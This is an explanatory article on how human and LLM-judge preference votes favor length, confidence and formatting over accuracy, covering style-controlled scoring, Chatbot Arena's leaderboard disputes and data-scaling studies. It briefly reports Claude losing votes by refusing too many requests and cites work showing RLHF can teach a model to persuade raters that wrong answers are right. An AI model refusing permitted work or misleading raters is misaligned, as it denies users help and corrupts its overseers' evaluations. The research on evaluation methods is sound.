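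The evidence that the base model is the limit is incomplete, though, because the team used the model's size as a stand-in for its quality and tested only supervised fine-tuning. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning guided by ChatGPT might have worked better than copying its answers.

### The effect of sounding sure

The imitation models differed from their base models in many ways, so that study cannot show how much of their appeal came from their confident tone. Hosking and Blunsom varied the tone directly. They had five models write 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, some under a hidden instruction to be cautious, to be authoritative, or to use simple or technical language. One group of crowd workers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves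 to estimate the true error rates.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use short, simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex, technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd workers reported three times as many errors in the cautious answers as in the authoritative ones, while the researchers found half as many errors in the cautious answers. In the authoritative answers, the researchers found about eleven errors for every one the crowd reported. These figures exclude the model's refusals.

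Complexity had a weaker effect. The crowdworkers found about as many errors in complex answers as in simple ones, though the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones.

The researchers' percentages are less certain than the crowd's because each one comes from only about 50 or 60 answers. A rate of 24.6% matches 14 errors in 57 answers and 12.5% matches 6 in 48, so the difference could be chance. The gap between the crowd and the researchers on authoritative answers is much too large to be chance. If the cautious answers did contain fewer errors, it was probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

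Raters also tended to give higher quality scores to answers they rated as more assertive (a correlation of 0.68) or more complex (0.53). They gave the lowest scores to answers written under an instruction to be cautious. This doesn't prove that they were rewarding confidence for its own sake. The instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters may describe a good answer as assertive because it is good.

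In an earlier part of the same study, Hosking and Blunsom found that raters' overall impression of an answer can affect how they judge its facts. They paired some answers with the wrong prompt. Raters marked these answers down for factual accuracy as well as relevance, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

If raters reward confidence, training on their preferences may produce more of it. At a given level of quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models in Hosking and Blunsom's study. They call this result preliminary because the models were built on different base models. Later work has shown more directly that RLHF can teach a model to persuade raters that a wrong answer is right.

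### Lawyers and long documents

Specialists, like crowd workers, respond to features other than accuracy. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience to judge the kind of documents they handle at work. The 30 tasks included drafting counterarguments to a brief and explaining when a warrant agreement expires. For each task, the team instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents that were excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, such as precision and depth of analysis.

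The lawyers preferred the document from the higher level in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons. Each lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers who had compared the same two levels on the same task 66.2% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the team generated 50 versions for every task and level, so the lawyers mostly read different documents.

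The excellent documents were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and the higher-level document was the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. The lawyers were clearly not just choosing the longer document, or they would have picked the higher-level one almost every time.

To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. The team kept the excellent document in each pair and had Claude rewrite the weaker one, which had been shorter, to be longer by about the same amount. The share of votes for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

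They separated the effect of length with the same arithmetic that separates a judge's position bias from its real preference. Let L be the advantage from being longer and Q the advantage from everything else, both in percentage points. Then

before the rewrite: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after the rewrite: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

L is half the difference between the two results, or 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. Length is therefore associated with about 66% of the excellent documents' original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 12 lawyers, and its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

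Yang and colleagues warn against reading the 66% as the size of a bias. The instructions meant to produce better documents also produced longer ones, and a legal analysis that covers more exceptions needs more words. Rewriting the weaker document to make it longer may also have improved its content. The formula also assumes that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it.

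One result suggests that the lawyers used length as a shortcut. They chose the higher level in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest differences in length and 65.7% of those with the largest. If they had been rewarding extra analysis, their preference should have been clearer when the difference was bigger. Yang and colleagues think the lawyers may have responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was.

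### Taking length and style out of the score

If length affects votes, a statistician can estimate the effect and subtract it. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with a baseline model's answers. They fitted a regression of the form

log-odds of winning = model + φ · tanh(d) + prompt

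The first term is how much better the model is than the baseline, and the last allows for some prompts suiting the model more than others. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens out for large values, so making an already long answer longer adds little. The number φ measures how much length helps this model. The length-controlled win rate is the chance of winning recalculated with d set to zero.

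Suppose the model and prompt terms add up to 0.2 for some prompt, and length contributes another 0.6. The predicted chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. Without the length term it is 1 / (1 + e^−0.2), or 55%.

Controlling for answer length makes the test harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be as concise as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked it for as much detail as possible, the win rate rose to 64.3%. With length controlled, the win rates were 41.9% for the concise answers and 51.6% for the detailed ones.

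The corrected ranking also correlated more closely with Chatbot Arena's, at 0.98 instead of 0.94. This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo gave length more weight than Chatbot Arena's voters did. Those voters also like long answers, so the closer match isn't evidence that the corrected score measures accuracy. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves.

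The method can also take away credit an answer deserves. It estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length, so if one answer is longer because it includes a necessary warning, the correction may remove credit for the warning along with credit for the extra words. It can also create new ways to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters except where they were good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the shortened answers' losses to length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ brought it down to 12.2%.

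In 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, applied the same idea to human votes by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γz))

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

As before, a and b are the chatbots' strengths. The number γ measures how much voters favor the longer answer. Dividing by the total length makes 20 extra tokens count for more when the answers are short. With answers of 520 and 500 tokens, z is 0.02, and with 40 and 20 it is 0.33. The regression treats the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists the same way, each with its own γ.

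Length had by far the largest effect. With all four controls applied, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that had ranked surprisingly high, dropped below most of the leading models. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributes GPT-4o-mini's earlier success against Claude to its distinctive style of lists and line breaks, and to Claude refusing too many requests.

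However, users can fairly vote against an unnecessary refusal, and these controls may partly remove that penalty from the model's score. Refusals are usually short, so the regression can attribute some of the lost votes to length.

Li and colleagues describe a similar problem. When an answer to a reasoning question works through the steps, it becomes both longer and better. The regression can't distinguish the effect of length from that of better reasoning, so γ includes some of the value of the reasoning, and a chatbot that explains its work gets too little credit. Li and colleagues planned randomized trials to separate the two effects. In the meantime, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added controls for emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* These controls have the same problem, and Arena, the site that publishes the rankings, warns that positive answers may also tend to be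 better.

LIMA's published percentages can't be corrected in either of these ways, because the regressions need every vote together with the lengths of both answers.

### Getting better-informed votes

Statistical controls change the score after people have voted. A developer can also try to improve the votes themselves, most obviously by hiring experts, which Gudibande and colleagues recommend along with harder prompts. If 20% of a chatbot's answers contain a factual error, crowd workers who notice one error in ten would penalize 2% of the answers, while experts who notice nine in ten would penalize 18%.

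*JudgmentBench* shows that length influences even expert raters. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had experts, crowd workers and language models rate deliberately flawed answers, and reported a worrying bias in the ratings of those with factual errors. A specialist may also not notice when an explanation is too hard for a beginner to follow.

Another approach is to have raters check the facts before they vote. In Hosking and Blunsom's data, some crowd workers marked errors before giving an overall score, and their scores tracked nearly all types of error more closely than the scores of people who had only rated quality. Checking first therefore makes people give errors more weight, but only the errors they find. These workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, yet in ordinary answers they reported only about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did.

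Fact-checking also tends to favor answers that claim less. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of at least one error, compared with 14% for an answer with three. A rater who votes against any answer with a mistake will therefore often choose the shorter, less informative one. Grading the share of claims that are correct, or how serious the mistakes are, avoids most of this bias.

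A rubric replaces the overall vote with a list of criteria:

score = points for criteria met − deductions for faults

For a contract clause, for example, a rubric might give two points for capping the client's liability and one for defining the notice period, and deduct two for an invented citation. A clause that meets both requirements but cites an invented case would score 1. The rater has to check each item, so confident wording earns no points by itself, and other people can see where the points came from.

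The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* also scored documents on rubrics that other legal experts had written. The higher-level document got the higher score in only 54.2% of comparisons (counting ties as half), against 66.9% for direct choices. The median rubric score took 4.7 minutes, while a direct choice took 1.9. On about three-quarters of the individual criteria, documents from different levels got the same score. Yang and colleagues suggest that rubrics may miss qualities such as persuasive force, which experienced lawyers recognize but find hard to list in advance.

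The direct choices may have done better than the rubrics partly because they gave more credit for length. If length accounts for two-thirds of the direct choices' advantage, their win rate with length balanced out would be about 57%, close to what the rubrics achieved. This is only a hint, because the two figures come from different sets of comparisons and length may affect rubric scores too.

### What a rater has time to see

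The best defense of preference votes is that style is part of quality. A correct explanation isn't much help if the user can't follow it, and a well-chosen list can make instructions easier to carry out. A score that removed all effects of style would leave out part of what makes an answer useful to its reader.

The style people prefer also differs from the style language models expect them to prefer. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, studied 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. When they asked language models to write answers that would get more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. The answers that users upvoted stood out more for emotion and memorable expression. Forum popularity is a poor measure of quality, but the result is a reason not to assume that a style correction fitted to an LLM judge also suits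 human voters.

Benchmarks, the main alternative to votes, have their own problems. The commenter who found *MetaAI* overstated mentioned leaked questions, crowd-written tests with wrong or useless questions, and test sets filtered in ways that make their scores hard to interpret. Another commenter pointed out that MMLU, which Nardo wanted the LIMA team to use, measures abilities that this kind of tuning is unlikely to improve. Gudibande and colleagues concede that some of their own test questions may have been in ChatGPT's training data, which would exaggerate its lead. Votes on answers to new, open-ended prompts are much less prone to these problems.

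How far this defense goes depends on which errors a rater could have noticed. Hosking and Blunsom's figures for answers written without a hidden instruction give some idea:

| Type of error | Found by crowd workers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant material | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| Wrong format or length | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Repetition | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Misrepresents the request | 5.0% | 15.2% |
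| Factually wrong | 4.3% | 20.3% |

Crowd raters came fairly close to matching the researchers at spotting faults visible in the answer itself. They did worse when they had to compare the answer closely with the prompt, for example to notice that a summary changed what an article said, and worst when they had to know or look up a fact.

Raters had very little time to check facts. Hosking and Blunsom paid 30 pence for rating a pair of answers and 60 pence for checking a pair for errors, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, so a typical rating took no more than about 83 seconds and a typical error check no more than about 2 minutes 46 seconds. Reading two 170-word answers at 250 words a minute would take nearly all of the 83 seconds. The rater could notice that an answer was off topic, but would have no time to look anything up.

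The lawyers had more time but also much more to read. Based on the published differences in length, the three documents for a task probably totaled about 4,500 words, or 18 minutes of reading. At the median speed, a lawyer made all three comparisons in about six minutes. Many of the lawyers must have skimmed, and length is one of the few things a reader can judge reliably by skimming.

About a quarter of LIMA's 300 prompts came from AskReddit, where many questions ask for opinions or stories, and a crowd worker can judge answers to those about as well as anyone. When a prompt asks for advice, the worker can tell whether the answer is clear and addresses the situation, but perhaps not whether the advice is sound. On technical questions, a worker without the relevant knowledge mostly judges how the answer reads.

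It is hard to say whether this helped or hurt LIMA. Its training data favored long, well-organized answers in a consistent tone, which voters probably liked, but RLHF gave DaVinci003 and GPT-4 at least as much chance to learn whatever style raters reward. Votes are not reliable evidence that an answer is free of errors that take work to find. Mathematics is an extreme case because one wrong line can spoil a solution that otherwise looks fine. In one mathematics test, voters preferred the less accurate model.

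## Reading public voting leaderboards

Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on 300 prompts with hired voters. On Chatbot Arena, anyone on the internet can supply both the prompts and the votes. The site was later renamed LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) reported that it had 2.0 million votes by October 2024. Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026) reported that the text leaderboard alone showed 5.78 million votes on 339 models in April 2026.

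### From a vote to a rank

Arena ranks models using only votes from visitors who did not know which models they were comparing, according to its *FAQ*. After each vote, the site draws a new pair of models, and the visitor can vote again. About 70% of votes are the first in a session, but one session in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* contained 118 votes, so Arena's votes are not all independent.

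Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and computes a 95% interval for each score. The 2025 leaderboard code that LLMArena posted on Hugging Face defines a model's rank as one plus the number of models that are statistically better than it. One model is statistically better than another if the bottom of its interval is above the top of the other's, so several models can share first place.

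Since May 2026, some votes have come from ordinary chats. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says the site turns 10% of conversations with a single model into contests between two randomly chosen models. These prompts tend to be longer and harder, and the votes include no ties. Arena found that these voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry model, as it does for length and formatting.

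Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* gives the current rules:

- The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use or, under certain conditions, will be able to use within two weeks.
- A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually gets more.
- Developers can test unreleased models under code names, in as many variants as the system has room for. They see the results privately and can withdraw a variant.
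- If a developer releases a model after testing it this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.
- At least one model in every contest is public, and in at least 20% of contests both are.

### What a crowd adds, and what it costs

The most obvious gain over a fixed test is volume. A copy of the early 2025 leaderboard on Hugging Face gives xAI's Grok-3 preview a score of 1,404 from 9,871 votes, with an interval of +5 to −6 points. On the same scale, LIMA's result against DaVinci003 has an interval of about ±35 points. (This conversion and the other calculations below are new arithmetic unless a source is named.)

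Arena's voters also wrote the prompts, so they know what they wanted and may know enough to check the answer. New prompts arrive every day, which makes the test harder to memorize, but some are repeats. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 197,000 prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere, an AI company. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

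The organizers of a public voting leaderboard give up control over who votes, on what, and how carefully. Nobody recruits the voters to resemble a particular group of users. Singh and colleagues say that the voters lean toward developers, and cite a released sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that is strong in Russian could climb without improving. And since voters choose their own prompts, no two models answer the same set.

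### Publishing the best of many variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed criticism of Arena. Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million contests covering 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, as the paper discloses. Between January and March 2025 they also collected 5,800 contests from the live site and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker, but Arena did not dispute them in its published reply.

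If a developer tests several variants and publishes only the best score, that score will be too high on average, even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose there are N equal variants, and each measured score has a random error with standard deviation s. The largest error is below z·s only if all N errors are, so

P(largest error < z·s) = Φ(z)^N

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. With 10 variants this probability reaches 50% at z = 1.50, and with 27 at z = 1.95. The average largest error is slightly higher, at 1.54 and 2.00 standard deviations. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of 10 variants therefore appears about 15 points better than it is, and the best of 27 about 20. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of contests, which few users would notice, but it can be worth several places.

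The effect shrinks as votes accumulate. Taking Grok-3's interval as a guide to how the standard error depends on the number of votes gives these average gains:

| Equal variants tested | About 800 votes each (standard error 10) | About 3,000 votes each (standard error 5) | About 10,000 votes each (standard error 2.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points | 4 points |
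| 27 | 20 points | 10 points | 6 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points | 6 points |

This agrees with the site's own estimate. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The larger figures in *The Leaderboard Illusion* come from a simulation, and they conflict, since one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and another gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objects that the result depends on how widely the variants' scores are assumed to vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. The objection is sound, because a gain of 100 points from 10 equal variants would require a standard error of about 65 points, far larger than Arena's.

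Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, since two identical models would score at least that far apart about a quarter of the time. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can publish only the higher score benefits from the noise.

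Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, so the higher-scoring version was probably better by the voters' standards. This supports LMArena's argument that testing helps developers find their best model, which is useful to everyone.

LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. This is correct for random error. If a model has 1,000 old votes with a 15-point bias and then collects 2,000 new ones, the bias falls to about 5 points. But a developer who tries 27 variants is also likely to choose the one whose style Arena's voters like best, and new votes won't remove that advantage if the new voters have the same tastes.

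The two sides still disagree about access. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favored developers knew they could test many variants, and report finding no academic lab that did so. LMArena says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any developer could take part, and that from January 2025 it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But it promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy did not make this clear.

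Singh and colleagues asked Arena to cap the number of private variants, for example at three, and to publish every score permanently. Arena's current rules require neither. Its main concession is the preliminary label, which now applies to any model tested before release. The original plan covered only developers who had tested more than ten models at once.

### Unequal shares of votes and data

Arena shows some models much more often than others. Singh and colleagues report that in early 2025 the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a startup, was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. According to its current rules, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. Even if that is true, a model that appears more often gets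 a narrower confidence interval, and its developer gets more data.

The dispute over how much data open models receive is mostly about definitions. LMArena says Singh and colleagues reported the share as only 8.8% when it was actually 40.9%. In the current version of their paper, fully open-source models received 8.9%, and models that developers can download but whose training is not fully open received another 29.7%. The total is 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

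To measure how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on three mixtures, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the examples from Arena. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. The paper's often-quoted gain of 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%.

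LMArena correctly objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an LLM judge and no human votes, so the result does not show a 112% gain on Arena. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model tuned on this kind of prompt would gain as much with human voters. The experiment does show that training on examples resembling the test can more than double a win rate without adding knowledge. The three models scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

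Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, though it listed only 47 as retired. This affects the rankings if the mix of prompts changes. In one of their simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% on another. B wins 83% of contests if nine in ten prompts are of the first kind, and 27% if nine in ten are of the second. If Arena retires D before the mix changes, D keeps the score it earned on the old prompts. LMArena promised to mark retired models and, according to the current rules, keeps a public list of them.

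### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta entered a model named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on the leaderboard, but the Maverick that people could download was a different version. The site said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reprinted in Willison, 2025, a software developer's blog post). The site released more than 2,000 of its contests for inspection, added the downloadable version, and announced plans to update its policies. Press reports at the time put the experimental version second and the downloadable one 32nd.

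The two versions' common name suggests that they shared a base model. If they did, most of the 30-place difference between them came from post-training, which means that tuning a model to please voters can change its rank dramatically without changing what it learned in pretraining. A simpler problem is that the rank belonged to a model that users could not download.

Under Arena's current rules, a developer who wants a model's score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two models differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released version.

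### How secure is first place?

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Testing every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes, and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to check. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two (0.003%) changed the leader. The top two models were preview versions of GPT-4, and both deleted votes were losses by the runner-up to much weaker models.

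An upset like that has a large effect because each vote moves a model's score in proportion to how surprising the result is:

push on the score = result − predicted chance of winning

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If a strong model has a 90% chance of beating a weak one, a win raises the strong model's score by 0.1 and a loss lowers it by 0.9, so one loss cancels nine wins.

One vote has little effect on a score based on thousands. Suppose a model has played 2,000 contests with an average 75% chance of winning. Deleting one loss in a contest it had a 90% chance of winning raises its score by roughly 0.9 / (2,000 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 0.0024, or 0.4 points on Arena's scale. Deleting two such losses raises it by 0.8 points. The standard error of the score is about 9 points. Deleting two votes can therefore reverse the order of two models less than a point apart, but the data could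 not have shown which model was better with so small a gap.

Other results in the study support this explanation. After Huang and colleagues removed all of the runner-up's contests, the leader's closest rival was further behind, and they had to delete 38 votes to change the leader. When they instead deleted a random 1% of the original votes, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. Basketball rankings, which careless voters can't affect, were also fragile. Deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

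MT-Bench's top ranking was more stable, with 92 of 3,355 human votes needed to change its leader. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert voters and carefully designed questions explain the difference. It also included only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely.

Reporting intervals helps but doesn't remove the problem. Deleting 29 votes still changed which models shared first place under Arena's interval rule. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, senior author Tamara Broderick says of voters like the two in the study that "maybe they mis-clicked or weren't paying attention". A developer's advertised first place may depend on a couple of such votes, though deleting a handful of votes would not move a model from the middle of the table to the top.

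Widespread careless voting can also change rankings. Zhao and colleagues followed three models after replacing a share of the votes in a version of the same dataset with random ones. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13B-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7B-chat stayed 21st. Random votes pull win rates toward 50%, so at that level a true rate of 60% would become 59%. In the crowded middle of a leaderboard, a one-point change can move a model several places. Nobody knows what share of Arena's real votes are careless.

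Careless voters are also hard to identify by how often they disagree with others, because careful raters can disagree often too. Zhao and colleagues gave four motivated computer science students unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions on qualities such as reasoning and organization. The students' chance-corrected agreement never exceeded 0.27. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models instead, since people who disagree about single answers often agree about which models are better.

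Deliberate manipulation does more damage than careless voting because the false votes push in the same direction. When 10% of the votes favored a chosen model, each of the three models rose by at least four places. Huang and colleagues cite other work in which a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks. Arena filters out bots, limits votes from each internet address and looks for unusual voting patterns. But Zhao and colleagues reported that its bot checks failed to stop an automated test in October 2024.

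### Four things to check before trusting a rank

The interval and the number of votes are the first things to check. Two models with the same rank may not be equal, because Arena's rule for separating them is strict. With intervals of ±5.5 points, one model must lead by 11 points to rank higher, although a lead of about 8 points would be significant in an ordinary test at the 5% level. But a one-place difference in a crowded part of the table may mean nothing. Preliminary scores need extra caution because the developer may have chosen the model from many variants.

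The next step is to find the category that matches the intended use. Arena has separate leaderboards for text, images, documents, web development and other uses, and the general text ranking averages over whatever visitors ask. A score based partly on riddles and movie recommendations is of little use to someone choosing a model to summarize contracts.

Readers can then compare a model's ranks with and without style control, which Arena publishes for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. In the early 2025 table, Grok-3 tied for first by default and ranked third with style control. A large drop suggests that length and formatting account for part of a model's success, though style control can also remove credit for useful detail.

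The last thing to check is whether the listed model and its settings match what is on offer. In September 2026 Arena listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on its text leaderboard at the "high" effort setting and on its web-development leaderboard at "max". Someone using a lower effort setting may get worse answers than the ones that earned either rank. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of the rules, also let developers choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. A customer who uses the same model without those instructions may get answers in a different style from the ones people voted for.

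## Testing accuracy as the number of examples grows

Leaderboard votes, like the votes on LIMA, record which answers people liked. A researcher can test whether a thousand examples are enough to make a model accurate by tuning copies of one base model on progressively larger sets of examples and giving each copy the same questions with known answers. If the scores level off early, a few examples were enough for that task.

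LIMA compared models tuned on increasingly large training sets by having GPT-3.5 grade their answers for helpfulness, and the grades stayed flat. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) measured accuracy instead and found that it kept rising as the number of examples grew.

### How fast accuracy rises

The models came from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They were tuned on mathematics, code, instruction following and questions that require combining two facts. The mathematics problems were grade-school word problems from GSM8K. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to give the total. The training answer breaks the problem into smaller questions, then gives 72 after a fixed marker.

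The scores followed a power law:

P = a · D^(1/b)

P is the score in percent, D is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and task. Ten times as many examples multiply the score by 10^(1/b), so a large b means a flat curve. For Llama-3-8B, b was 7.66 on mathematics and 23.43 on code, which means that a tenfold increase in data raised the score by about 35% on mathematics and 10% on code, relative to where it was. The published constants give these predictions for GSM8K:

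| Base model | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 7,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 15% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 33% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36% | 48% | 62% |
| Llama-3-70B | 53% | 69% | 85% |

(These predictions, and the other calculations below, are new arithmetic on published figures unless a source is named.)

None of these models has reached its limit at 1,000 examples. The base model matters at least as much as the number of examples. The 70B model does better with 100 examples than the 8B model does with 1,000, and the 8B model would need more than 2,000 to match it.

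The formula can't hold for any number of examples, since it predicts that Llama-3-8B would reach 100% accuracy at about 280,000. A curve this shallow is also hard to tell apart from a logarithm over the range tested, so the evidence for a steady rise is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape.

A fair test needs different training settings for small datasets. Raghavendra and colleagues found that batch size, the number of examples used for each parameter update, had a big effect when the training set was small. For the smaller models, they used batches of 2 when tuning on up to 100 examples, 8 for up to 1,000, and 16 beyond that. With a batch size of 16, one pass through 100 examples would have given only about six updates, and the small set could have looked bad simply because the model had barely trained.

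GSM8K is public, so a model could have seen the answers in pretraining. To check for this, the researchers also tested the tuned versions of Llama-3-8B on GSM1k, a private set of problems, and found a similar trend.

On a test of instruction following, training on ten times as many examples raised Llama-3-8B's score by 21% with Conifer, whose requests are detailed and have many constraints, but by only 12% with Dolly, whose requests are simpler. The researchers attribute the difference to data quality, though they note that Conifer's prompts are also much closer to those in the test. Resemblance to the test probably also explains why these curves rise at all, even though the imitation models tuned on a broad mix of ChatGPT's output had flat benchmark scores.

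### Format first, reasoning later

To see what models learned from the extra examples, Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to check wrong answers for different kinds of error. On the clip problem, leaving out the marker before the answer would be a format error, writing 48 + 24 = 62 would be a calculation error, and doubling April's sales to get May's would be a reasoning error. Format errors leveled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

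This could explain why LIMA's grades, which were higher for good layout but did not measure accuracy, stayed flat. The smallest training set in that experiment had 2,000 examples, well past the point where format errors leveled off here. However, GSM8K has one rigid format and a general chatbot has to learn many, so a chatbot may need more than 100 examples.

The same study compared accuracy with an LLM judge's preferences. On GSM8K, a model tuned in LIMA's style got 14.7% of the answers right, and one tuned on GSM8K's own training problems got 46.5%. But the judge preferred the LIMA-style model in 84.4% of comparisons.

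If both sets of figures cover the same questions, the judge preferred a wrong answer from the LIMA-style model to a right one from the task-specific model in at least 16.2% of comparisons. The task-specific model answered 46.5% of questions correctly and the LIMA-style model 14.7%, so only the task-specific model was right on at least 46.5 − 14.7 = 31.8% of questions. The LIMA-style model failed to win 15.6% of comparisons. Even if all of those were on questions that only the task-specific model got right, the LIMA-style model still won on the remaining 31.8 − 15.6 = 16.2%.

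The percentages printed in that row of the results do not add up to 100%, so the 84.4% may be a misprint, and the 16.2% depends on it. The accuracy figures alone show that LIMA-style tuning did much worse on this task, but they do not show that a thousand examples are too few, because the two training sets also differ in content. LIMA's data consists mostly of advice, explanations and stories, while the other model was trained on the kind of problem in the test. The 1,000-example column in the table above is a fairer test of quantity because its examples are all GSM8K problems.

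On the questions that combine two facts, the judge's preferences did follow accuracy. An LLM judge's preferences can therefore reflect accuracy well on one reasoning task and poorly on another, so a developer has to check the judge against known answers for each task.

### Facts from after pretraining

If knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining, post-training should not help much with facts the model has never seen. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this with events from after the models' knowledge cutoff. They gave the models information about each event through either fine-tuning or the prompt, then asked one question about the event and another that needed one more step of reasoning. They compared a base model with a copy first tuned to answer multi-step questions about only older facts.

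| Model | Fine-tuned on the event: direct question | Fine-tuned on the event: extra step | Event in the prompt: direct question | Event in the prompt: extra step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65% | 37% | 49% | 34% |
| Tuned on multi-step questions | 81% | 55% | 86% | 71% |

When the event was in the prompt, both models had the same new information, but the tuned model got twice as many of the harder questions right. Its earlier training had therefore made it better at using facts it had never seen. A base model tuned on LIMA's examples scored 48% on the harder questions with the event in its prompt. Tuning on general examples thus raised the score by about 14 points, compared with 37 for practice on multi-step questions.

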